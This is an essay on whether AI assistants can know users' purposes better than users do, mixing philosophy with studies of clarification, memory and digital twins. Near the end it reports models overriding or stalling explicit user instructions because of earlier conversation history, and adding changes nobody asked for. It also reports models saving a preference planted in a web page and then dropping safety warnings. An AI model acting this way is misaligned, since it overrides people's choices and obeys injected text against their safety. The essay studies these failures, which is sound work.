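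People can answer many questions about their own attitudes without looking inward. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world. Likewise, a user who asks herself whether she intends to apply for a job thinks about the salary and the commute. She can treat her conclusion as her intention because her own thinking settles what she intends. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, contrasts this with what another person can do. Someone else can go through the same reasons and assess her intention or recommend a different one, but however much he knows, his conclusion doesn't become her intention unless she adopts it.

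If this is right, the epistemic argument needs some adjustment. Critics of views like Moran's ask why deciding should count as *knowing*. Normally a person's knowledge depends on the facts, as when she knows where her dog is, but here what she intends depends on what she decides. She does know her intention once she has formed it, but the decision was hers because only she could form that intention.

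Moran calls this power that people have over their own minds "partial, fragile, and imperfect". A man with a phobia of dogs may conclude that a spaniel is harmless and still be terrified of it. People also reach conclusions that turn out to be rationalizations, and they sometimes have to learn about themselves from evidence, as an outsider would. Several philosophers doubt that the account extends to desires. A user who decides to take a job can't also decide to enjoy it.

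### Predicting a decision and knowing an end

When a question is deliberative, an assistant can correctly predict what someone will choose without having known her end. Suppose a user hasn't decided whether she cares more about a high salary or about living near her sister. An assistant that has read her messages gives a 90% chance that she will choose to live near her sister, and she does. The assistant knew a good deal about her inclinations. But if her decision settled how she weighs money against family, the assistant could not have known that weighting beforehand, because it didn't exist. Goodin rejected the comparison with court-watchers as an account of interests in general, but it fits this case well.

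A forecast this good is enough for interpretation, for instance when the assistant chooses which flats to show her first. But it can't replace her decision, because she may still decide the other way, and telling her the forecast may affect what she decides. If the assistant turns down the distant job for her without telling her, she never makes the decision, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

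Forecasts are even less useful for defending an override. By the time the assistant considers overriding the user, she has already told it her decision. If it had predicted a different choice, the prediction was wrong. To justify the override, it would have to claim something else, such as that she will change her mind later or that she has chosen something she doesn't really want.

On Moran's account, an observer can still know a lot about a person. If the user decided in March to leave academic life, that decision is a fact about her in April. A friend who read her messages could know it and remind her of it when she wavers. But only she can reopen the question of whether to leave. According to Moran, when a person seriously asks herself whether to go on feeling as she does, the feeling is no longer settled, whereas an observer can ask the same question about her without unsettling it.

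### Ryle and Carruthers: reading oneself like anyone else

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied in 1949 that people have privileged access to their own minds. In a passage that Davidson quotes, he says that a person in principle finds out about himself in the same way he finds out about anyone else. He has the advantage of always being present, but that is a difference of degree, and other people can reduce it. For example, a man's conversation surprises his wife less than it did when they were engaged.

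Peter Carruthers defends a modern version of this idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. He proposes that the mind has a single system for detecting thoughts and motives, which evolved for reading other people and was only later used on oneself. It interprets sensory information in light of the situation to infer what someone wants. When people use it on themselves, that information includes the words and images in their own heads.

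Krista Lawlor also thinks that people often interpret themselves. She describes a woman, Katherine, who is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" come to mind. Katherine can't tell from the words alone whether she wants a second child or is only daydreaming. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want another child.

Davidson agrees with Ryle that a special way of knowing can't explain first person authority, but thinks the authority obviously exists. People normally know what they think before they say or do anything, and they seldom consult evidence about it even when they have some. This seems right for everyday intentions. A user who means to send a letter tonight doesn't infer it from her behaviour. It is less convincing for large questions that people settle slowly, such as whether to have a child or leave a profession,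 where Katherine's position is familiar. People could also be interpreting themselves without noticing, since Davidson says that hearers usually interpret speakers without pausing to think.

If people know their ends by interpretation, an observer could in principle know them better. Old friends sometimes do, and may notice, for example, that you threaten to resign every February. But the user still has evidence that the observer lacks. Even Ryle accepted that nobody else can overhear a user's silent conversations with herself, and only she can run Katherine's test and feel the result. The assistant, for its part, may have an exact record of what she wrote and has mostly forgotten, and it has no self-image to protect when reading it. Which of them would do better depends on how much of the relevant evidence reaches the assistant and how well actual systems use it.

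These accounts may not all be rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they often try to explain knowledge of different mental states, and that some philosophers think people know their minds by several methods. This fits ends, which are of more than one kind. A user settles what she is trying to do largely by deciding, so no observer can know it before she does. But she may have to work out from evidence what she has cared about for years, and a well-informed observer could sometimes do that better than she can.

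### What the assistant could know in version C

In version C of the cover-letter case, the assistant has months of conversations suggesting that the user doesn't want the job she is applying for. It might infer that she will withdraw later or resign within a year. That forecast could be correct even if she isn't wrong about anything now, because people can want a job in June and stop wanting it in October. The forecast therefore gives the assistant no grounds for thinking that it knows her present end better than she does. If the assistant tells her the forecast, she can weigh it along with her other reasons.

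The assistant's more ambitious claim is that she doesn't want the job even now. To justify that claim, the assistant would need good evidence, and something like Carruthers's view would have to be true, at least for desires of this sort. She may write to the assistant mainly after bad days, which would make its record a poor sample of her feelings. She may also dislike the field but want the salary, in which case every complaint is sincere and applying still makes sense. She may not have decided how to weigh the salary against her dislike of the field until this job came up.

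Goodin discusses a case that looks more favourable to the assistant. He argues that when smokers have repeatedly tried to quit, their attempts are better evidence of what they want than their continued smoking. Version C also sets a person's history against her present choice, but the user has only complained about a field, which falls well short of trying to avoid this job. The assistant would have a stronger case if she had asked it three times to help her leave the field for good and had each time applied for another post in it the following week. Her decisions would then have stopped governing what she does, and on Moran's own account she would no longer have the last word on what she intends. Even so, the assistant would have to work out which of her conflicting decisions, if either, expressed what she wanted.

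The assistant could ask her. One philosophical objection is that people asked about an attitude may form a new one on the spot instead of reporting the one they had. That would spoil a test of what she wanted last month, but the assistant needs to know what to do with her letter, and a new decision is as useful for that as an old one. The wording of the question matters more. "Your messages show that you don't want this job" puts her in the position of Kate with her therapist. The assistant would do better to ask her to picture her first Monday there and say how she feels about it.

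## What can an assistant not tell from a request?

In version C, the assistant could draw on months of stored conversations. An assistant has far less information when the user is new or has turned memory off.

The assistant has her request and the draft letter she attached. It also has the developer's instructions, which the company running the service puts before every conversation. A job site might use them to tell the assistant to keep letters under a page, for example. From its training, the assistant has learned general patterns, such as how people write cover letters and how employers tend to react to them. Some assistants can also search the web, which is how the assistant in version B could find the employer's rule. Only the request and the draft are about this user in particular, and the draft leaves out her doubts and her other applications because she wrote it to impress an employer.

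The user has a good deal more to go on:

| What the user has | In the cover-letter case | What the assistant sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims | She wants this job only as a fallback | That she is applying |
| Trade-offs | She would take less pay for a shorter commute | Nothing |
| Constraints | Her savings run out in March | Nothing |
| Earlier attempts | She sent six letters with the paragraph in and got no replies | Nothing |
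| Other people's wishes | The hiring manager turns away candidates with doctorates | Nothing |

An assistant can easily overlook her earlier attempts. Her six unanswered letters gave her some evidence about what doesn't work in her own case, and she may be asking for the deletion because of it.

### Why users leave out what matters

Users could give an assistant more context by writing longer requests, but explaining why a paragraph should be cut can take longer than deleting it by hand. Users also tend to leave out facts they have lived with for months, because those facts no longer seem worth mentioning. The missing facts therefore tend to be the ones users know best, which are often the reasons for their requests.

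Users sometimes leave out details for other reasons. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may not know enough about a subject to see which details matter. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that people often start asking before they have worked out what they want, and that they soften or hide their wishes for social reasons.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people add to a question after a disappointing answer. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked questions from their own work to a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a report. They reworded a question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% left out the scope of the question (a period, a place, a group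 of people), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. The study can't show how often requests in general are incomplete, because it included only questions that the agent failed to answer well the first time.

People seem to know roughly which facts about themselves matter. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) gave regular users of language models a list of 14 personal facts, such as income and health conditions, and asked which they would be most likely to mention when seeking advice. Professionals ranked the same facts by relevance to safe advice. The two groups' top five lists had an average of 4.5 facts in common on health topics and 3.75 on financial topics. But choosing from a list is easier than remembering to mention something, and what users say they would mention may differ from what they actually type.

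### Hayek on the circumstances of time and place

The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the best-known account of why outsiders lack this sort of knowledge. He was asking whether an economy should be planned by one central authority or by many separate people. He grants that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. But he thinks people forget a second kind, "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", in which practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty and filling them.

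Hayek argues that a central authority can't get this knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may decide a particular case. Training a language model on other people's writing has a similar effect. The model may learn about how employers treat doctorates in much finer detail than a table of figures could hold, but it can't learn what one hiring manager told one applicant on the phone last Tuesday.

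Hayek's argument supports the user less firmly than it supports the shipper, because an assistant can ask her about her circumstances. Hayek says that good use of local knowledge requires either leaving the decision to the person who has it or making it with that person's active cooperation, and an assistant that asks her is doing the second. Knowledge of particular circumstances also need not be private, as the website rule in version B shows. Hayek agrees that the "man on the spot" needs information from further away as well as local knowledge to decide.

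Hayek thinks prices supply that information in a market. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Similarly, an explicit instruction such as "Delete the paragraph" can give the assistant the user's conclusion without the facts behind it. The comparison is loose because a price reflects what many people know, while an instruction reflects what one person knows or wrongly believes. How much an assistant should infer from an instruction therefore depends on how often people give it by mistake.

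### How much evidence is an explicit request?

Probability theory can express Mill's general presumptions exactly, as *prior probabilities*, meaning how likely something is before one learns anything about the particular person. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 applicants with doctorates are better off keeping the paragraph. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An assistant judging by the prior alone would expect deletion to be a mistake.

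But the user has asked for it, and people with a reason to delete the paragraph ask more often than people without one. Suppose that half of the 200 who should delete it ask for deletion, which makes 100 people. Of the 800 who should keep it, suppose 2% ask anyway, which makes 16. Among the 116 who ask, deletion is right for 100:

P(deletion serves her, given that she asks) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.116 ≈ 86%

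Version A goes wrong because the assistant's belief about doctorates is true of most applicants but false of most applicants *who ask for the deletion*. If the assistant kept the paragraph for everyone who asked, it would help 16 people and harm 100.

General patterns are still useful for interpreting requests. Of the 884 applicants who don't ask for the deletion, 784 (about 89%) are better off keeping the paragraph. So when a user has left a detail open, what suits most people is a reasonable guess, but a user who has made an explicit choice belongs to a much smaller and less typical group.

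The result depends heavily on how many people ask by mistake:

| Share asking for deletion among those who should keep the paragraph | Probability that deletion serves a user who asks |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 86% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 12.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 33% |

If 50% of people who should delete the paragraph ask to delete it, and 12.5% of people who should keep it also ask, a request shifts the odds from four to one against deletion to even. Suppose a popular video falsely claims that recruiters throw away letters from anyone with a doctorate. Many more people would then ask for the deletion by mistake, so the same request would be weaker evidence that deletion is right. The assistant couldn't tell from the wording whether a user had spoken to the hiring manager or watched the video.

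A strong enough prior can also outweigh the request. In version B, the website rule might mean that 99% of this employer's applicants should keep the paragraph. With the original asking rates, the probability that deletion serves a user who asks for it falls to about 20%, so she has probably made a mistake. If the assistant tells her about the rule and she repeats the instruction, the probability rises to 82%, assuming that 90% of users with a good reason would repeat it but only 5% of those without one would. Her choice is much better evidence once she has confirmed it knowing the relevant fact.

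A developer would struggle to estimate the real numbers, because it can count how many users ask for a deletion but seldom learns whether the deletion helped them. Even an accurate probability wouldn't determine what the assistant should do, because one kind of mistake may harm the user far more than the other.

### How much does missing background change an answer?

Several groups of researchers have had a language model judge the same advice twice, first without information about the user and then with it. Kempermann and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary questions about health and money, without giving any personal details. Professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients who were more or less vulnerable because of things like illness, debt or isolation. For highly vulnerable clients, the average safety score fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 once the judge saw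 the profile. For clients with few vulnerabilities, it stayed the same or rose slightly. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that judging an answer without information about the user means judging it for an implicit average user.

They then added up to five facts about the client to the question. Scores for answers to highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, but the scores with and without the profile still differed by about a point. So a user who volunteers more than most people would may still leave out something that matters. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

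Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model judged ChatGPT's answers in 5,657 health conversations twice, first alone and then against a profile compiled from the same user's earlier chats. With the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country; in India, it rose from 29% to 44%. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while 6 to 10% of those first rated high-risk became low-risk. Ratings changed most for advice on fitness and lifestyle. For example, heavy lifting is fine for most people who ask about it but dangerous for someone recovering from surgery.

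A judge may score more cautiously after reading about a user's illnesses, even if they are irrelevant to her question. That can't fully explain the results, because between 11 and 14% of conversations scored better with the profile. The donors were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, and the conversations with enough history to rescore were already riskier than average.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar pattern for models that answer questions about images. All eight models scored higher on all five measures of personalized safety when they were given background about the user. But one of the measures was how well the answer fitted the user's situation, and an answer written without knowing that situation was bound to score badly on it.

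These results support Mill's premise about circumstances but complicate the epistemic argument. Users in the health study knew the relevant facts, since they had mentioned them in earlier chats, but many left them out of their questions. Someone may know all about her operation and not realize that it matters for an exercise plan. She then knows more about her circumstances than the assistant does, but that doesn't make her the better judge of what to do.

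Missing information does not always make an answer much worse. Wen and colleagues removed details from questions in three sets of research tasks and scored the agents' answers against what the full question had asked for. Removing the scope or making a technical term vaguer usually lowered the scores substantially. Removing stated preferences, such as a request for a comparison, lowered them less, and often not by a statistically significant amount. This is mild evidence that assistants can guess some of what users want. But these preferences concerned the contents and layout of a report, which are far easier to guess than whether somebody wants to leave academia.

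When everything was removed at once, GPT-5.4's average score on one set of tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.22. Its citations supported its claims about as often as before, so a reader would have had little warning that the answers were worse. In one example, a different agent was given a question about using a drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy, but with the mention of tonsils removed. It wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood from their lungs. It also drew its search terms less from the question and more from what Wen and colleagues take to be patterns learned in training. They found the same shift in all three agents.

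### Do assistants notice what is missing?

An assistant that noticed the gap could ask about it. Qian and colleagues tested how much models uncover by asking. A program based on GPT-4o played a traveller who named a trip but gave only hints of her preferences, and only when the model asked about the right thing. If she wanted a direct flight, for instance, she would mention her packed schedule. Eleven models had up to 20 turns each to question her, search for options and make recommendations.

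In the main test, where a model could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, Claude 4 Sonnet's questions uncovered 26% of the traveller's preferences, the most of any model tested. When models could recommend several options, its questions uncovered 31%. GPT-4o's recommendation score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 with the extra options because it had more guesses, even though its questions uncovered only 13% of the preferences, down from 24%.

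All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions. Qian and colleagues also combined their artificial traveller's preferences at random, whereas real people's preferences tend to go together. Someone who wants a business-class seat probably doesn't want a hostel. General patterns should therefore predict real travellers' preferences better than this one's.

Later tests mostly find that models guess much more often than they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes three models given office tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning the user. Across 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 asked in only 13 to 18% of cases even after they removed all three kinds of detail. In more than half of the cases, it showed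 no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

Huang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 20,160 runs. They wrote versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version in four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and the text it sees. The models asked for clarification in about 9 to 11% of the incomplete tasks in three harnesses and 27% in the fourth, so how often an assistant asks depends partly on its harness.

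Leaving out constraints produced the most misleading results. With full instructions, the agents completed 77% of tasks and almost always kept to the rules. When Huang and colleagues left out the rules about what the agents could access or change, the agents still completed 77%, but every completed task broke one of the missing rules. The agents were hardly to blame, since nobody had given them those rules, but a user who forgets to mention a restriction gets back finished work that looks successful.

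Asking the user questions helps when models do it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete at least once in three attempts, then deleted parts of the instructions. The model completed 61% of the tasks with one piece of information missing and 39% with two missing. When it could question a simulated user, those figures rose to 74% and 81%. Vague phrases such as "the file" are common in everyday requests, and Pu and colleagues noticed that they could do more harm than leaving the detail out, because they often led the model to make a wrong assumption with confidence.

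Developers can also train models to ask clarifying questions. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a training method that got a model to ask before answering 86% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, the model correctly chose whether to ask 84% of the time.

All these tests concern details that the user left open, so they measure how well an assistant interprets a request. "Delete the paragraph about my doctorate" leaves no such detail open. The only sign that the assistant lacks information is that the instruction looks odd, and it can easily conclude that the user is wrong when she may know something it doesn't.

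### The same mistake across many users

A careers adviser who believes that every applicant should mention a doctorate will give some of her clients bad advice. Her mistake affects only her own clients, and they can get a second opinion from an adviser with different prejudices. When an assistant makes the same mistake, everyone who uses it gets the same bad advice, and asking again in a new conversation will probably not help. A rival company's assistant may also make the mistake if its developer trained it on much the same text.

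ChatGPT alone had over 700 million weekly users by 2025, according to figures that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite. If a million applicants behaved like the thousand in the example above, an assistant that always kept the paragraph would rescue 16,000 applications and spoil 100,000. The people whose applications it spoiled would all have unusual circumstances. Many of them would be exceptions to other presumptions too, since a chronic illness, for example, changes what is good advice about diet, exercise, travel and work. If the assistant defers instead, users make their own mistakes, which will vary unless many people have picked up the same bad advice.

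The health conversations give some indirect evidence that an assistant repeats the same errors. In all four countries, between 25 and 26% of apparently low-risk conversations became high-risk when judged with the user's profile, even though users in each country asked about different things and started from different levels of risk. A system that missed the same sorts of facts everywhere would produce that pattern. But a single model judged all the conversations, and its biases could have made the countries look more alike than they are.

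A developer can correct a shared mistake for everybody at once, while a thousand careers advisers would each need persuading. But the developer has to find the mistake first, and an applicant who gets no reply rarely learns why, so she has little to report. New versions don't reliably remove such mistakes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations, judged without profiles, rose with each main version of ChatGPT's model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. They could not fully separate the model's effect from that of the period in which people used it.

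## Can an assistant learn a user's purposes from memory and past behaviour?

Much of what an assistant can't tell from one request is in the user's earlier conversations, her files or her calendar. Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, and some can read documents or watch a screen. If the user's advantage is only that she has more information about herself, as Ryle thought, it should shrink with every month of history the assistant stores. The only things the assistant couldn't learn this way would be decisions she hasn't made yet.

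Systems that learn about a user from her history usually work in three steps. They collect records of what she has said and done. A language model then infers something more general from the records, such as a taste for short answers or a motive for working late. When she makes a new request, the system picks out the inferences that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers.

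An assistant's records may be a poor sample of a user's life. The assistant may also draw the wrong inference from them, because the same behaviour fits several motives. Someone who spends an evening rewriting one paragraph may be a perfectionist, or she may be putting off the next paragraph. Even a correct inference may not apply to a new request. A user who nearly always wants short answers may want every detail about her mother's medication. A stored preference can thus go wrong in the same way as Mill's general presumptions, because it is true of most of her requests but may not be true of this one.

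### Inferring motives from a few days at the computer

*Behavior Latticing* makes a good case that an assistant can infer a user's purposes from her past behaviour. Its program takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, and a language model describes what she is doing. A second model looks for observations that recur or conflict, and suggests a motive that would explain them. It then repeats the process on the motives from different days to find those that hold across settings. In the paper's example, Amy asks ChatGPT to make her research paper more theoretical, then complains that the result is pretentious. The program infers that she wants to seem sophisticated but worries about being hard to follow.

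Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and rated statements about themselves from −3 to +3. For accuracy, they gave the inferred motives an average of 1.30 and gave plainer statements from an earlier system, which mostly reported what people did, 1.72. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real one. For revealing something important about who they were, they gave the motives 1.17 and the plainer statements −0.37.

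In a second test, *Behavior Latticing* used the inferred motives to propose things an assistant could do for 12 other people. They rated these proposals 4.60 out of 7 for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the task, but rated the two kinds equally useful. For a student preparing a research presentation, the proposal based only on the task was to write an outline. When the system used the inference that she turned to AI to cope with gaps in her knowledge, it proposed listing questions her examiners might ask.

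Some participants learned something about themselves. One thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. This fits the view that people partly interpret their own motives. But the study counted a motive as accurate only if the participant agreed with it. It therefore can't show that the program is right when the user disagrees, as happens whenever an assistant overrides a user. Agreement isn't conclusive either, as Kate's trust in her therapist showed.

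Participants caught mistakes in what the program inferred about them. It had observed one woman only during her spring break, and she found that several of its statements described only who she was that week. It told a man that cooking with friends was in tension with his research, which made him wonder for a moment whether his life was in disarray. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem. The program had gone beyond describing his behaviour and judged how he should weigh friends against work, which is part of his purpose. The paper discusses this case as an example of the risk of paternalism, and concludes that users need to be able to correct the program. It also notes that the program tends to overinterpret.

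### Copies tested on what people say later

A harder test is to predict what someone will say without showing her the prediction. *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) tried an early version of this idea. It found that a statistical model using people's Facebook likes predicted their scores on a personality questionnaire better than their friends did. But a personality score sums up how someone tends to behave, and doesn't show what she wants from a particular letter.

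Researchers now give a language model a lot of information about one person and have it answer new questions as that person would. They often call the result a *digital twin*. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built copies of 1,052 Americans, each of whom had talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and filled in surveys. The paper's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the copies. The table shows how often various predictions matched people's answers to General Social Survey questions about their attitudes and lives.

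| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best copies closed about two-thirds of the gap between predictions from demographic facts and people's own consistency. They reflected knowledge of individuals, since their answers matched the person's more often than they matched those of a model that had no information about her. The interviews directly revealed the answers to only about one question in ten. But the extra information didn't help predict how people would divide real money in economic games, where the best-informed copies did no better than guessing the average choice for everybody. Such choices show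 how a person trades one aim against another, so a failure on them matters more here than a failure on opinions would.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used people from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions. In the dataset paper's own first test, the copies had reached 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers when asked the same questions twice. Peng and colleagues asked the people and their copies new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They scored each copy by how close its answer was to the person's, so answering 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale earned 0.833.

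On average, copies given all 500 answers scored 0.748, and copies given only demographic facts scored 0.746. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all of the 0.748 reflects how people in general answer, so on its own it overstates how well the copies captured these individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes that a model can have a low average error on personality tests without capturing the individual.

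Peng and colleagues also checked whether the copies put people in the right order on each question. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. This was higher than the 0.145 for copies based on demographic facts, even though the fuller copies' answers were hardly any closer to people's actual answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Copies based on demographics might give 3 for both, while fuller copies might give 3 and 5. The fuller copies put the two people in the right order, but each rating is still off by one point.

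Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of all the copies was about as informative as the average of ten real people. That might be good enough for a company testing a slogan, which only needs to know how a group responds on average. But an assistant deciding what to do with one user's letter has to be right about that user, so it doesn't benefit from errors that cancel out across users.

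The newest results are better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built copies of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested the copies on 183 questions held back from them. The best accuracy was 78.8%, measured by how close the copies' answers were to the real ones, and the best correlation was 0.59. But the held-back questions came from the same survey used to build the copies, whereas Peng and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar experiments. Someone's answers about work and family probably reveal a lot about her other answers on those subjects. How much relevant evidence an assistant has depends on the request. It may have plenty about which flights a user likes and none about whether she would give up her profession.

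Peng and colleagues also found that their copies behaved more rationally than the people did and seemed to give more socially acceptable answers. This bias matters for odd-looking requests. A copy of the user in the cover-letter case might well keep the doctorate, because a sensible applicant usually would.

### How well do friends and relatives do?

People who have known someone for decades also predict her choices imperfectly. The best evidence comes from medicine, where a *surrogate*, often a relative, decides for a patient who no longer can. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of surrogates in 2006. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies asked patients which treatments they would want in situations such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked surrogates to predict the patients' answers. Across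 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. They did better on scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than on those involving dementia (58%).

These figures measure agreement about imagined situations. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether she still wants what she chose in the interview. Agreement can also be high when a surrogate knows nothing special about the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke treatment, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Their surrogates predicted this choice correctly in 192 cases, while a stranger who guessed that every patient wanted the drug would have been right in 195.

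A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the surrogate misread the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. The surrogates' own attitudes to risk might explain some of the errors. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. Such a surrogate may know what the patient would choose and still answer differently. An assistant could do the same if its developer had trained it to favour cautious choices.

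The evidence is mixed on whether conversation makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found that surrogates who had talked to the patient about treatment were no more accurate than those who hadn't. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which is worrying if their confidence grows faster than their knowledge. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences did considerably better, and another in which hearing the patient talk about her values helped them.

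Studies of gifts offer some evidence of how well people know each other's tastes. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, asked American students what their presents had cost and what they were worth to them, leaving out sentimental value. He estimated that between a tenth and a third of the money was wasted, least when the giver was a friend or partner and most when it was a more distant relative. Solnick and Hemenway (1996) replied with a survey in which respondents valued their gifts at more than the price. The two surveys asked about value differently, and a present is also a sign of affection, so neither is a clean test of givers' knowledge. Most givers also have to guess because nobody told them what to buy, whereas an assistant that overrides an explicit choice is more like a giver who has read the wish list and buys something else.

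The surrogates and the machine copies answered different questions, and blind guessing would have earned different scores on them, so the copies' higher score (72.8% against 68%) does not show that they were more accurate.

### A correct note applied to the wrong question

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when an assistant applies a stored preference to a question the user didn't have in mind when she expressed it. Five models answered 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety. Each question came with a few stored facts about the user that created a risk, and a good answer had to mention two or three critical points. Cahyono varied what else the assistant remembered about the user, and two other models judged which points each answer left out.

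When the memory contained only the facts, between 4 and 16% of answers missed a critical point. Adding "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory raised the share for every model, to 12% for GPT-6 Luna and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At least 78% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The user had asked for fewer words, and the assistant had in effect decided which dangers she didn't need to hear about.

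A note in memory may not even come from the user. In another test, the models summarized a web page that contained a planted preference, addressed to AI assistants, for very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved it every time as the user's own, and their later answers missed a critical point in 93% and 84% of cases, respectively. Gemini told a user with an attached garage to put her generator "Under an eave or awning" and didn't mention carbon monoxide. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted preference, so a developer can prevent this failure.

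For 20 of the questions, the right answer depended on the user's priorities, for example when choosing between two kinds of life insurance. With neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option for her without explaining the trade-off. After the planted note, DeepSeek picked one without explaining it in 95% of answers, and Gemini in 80%. A preference for short answers, stated by the user herself, raised both rates above 30%. Someone can want a short answer about insurance and still want to decide for herself how much the premiums matter.

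The models also applied their inferences too broadly. A user getting help with a task such as organizing a garage mentioned that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers and forms, and the models usually stored this as a general trait. Four of the five then omitted more of the critical points from unrelated answers than with neutral memory, but some of that increase came from having had an earlier conversation at all. Compared with the same conversation without the remark, only DeepSeek clearly omitted more.

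Cahyono did not show that anyone came to harm. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made plans from the answers, the planted note did not make its plans worse, but a language model can fill in a missing warning from its own knowledge more easily than many people can. The models were inexpensive, and no experts checked the critical points. Much of the loss came from shorter answers. One remedy worked fairly well. The model first listed what the user had to know, without looking at her preferences, and then wrote a short answer that included it. Her preferences still shaped the style of the answer but had less influence on what it told her. With notes that the user was anxious and liked brevity, and a request to keep things simple, the remedy cut DeepSeek's incomplete answers from 47% to 19%.

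### When the user changes her mind

In Cahyono's tests, the user had not specified what the answer should contain. *When History Overrides Intent* examines what assistants do when conversation history conflicts with an explicit instruction. Six models each spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about the executive's decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the earlier conversation, such as an offer to reinstate Alex after defending his removal, and gave no reason for the change.

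The models produced the message in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so all 45 times, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 4 times and otherwise usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Five of the models also received the same instructions with no history and complied in all 130 runs, so the resistance came from the earlier conversation rather than a general objection to the messages. In 71 of the 197 messages, the models made changes that nobody had requested, mostly adding apologies or softening the wording.

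A second scenario produced more serious changes. A founder decided, while talking to the assistant, to keep his company private and asked for an email telling the board. The assistant wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. In 45 it withheld the email, and in 36 it announced a pause or delay instead, which left open the plan he had just dropped.

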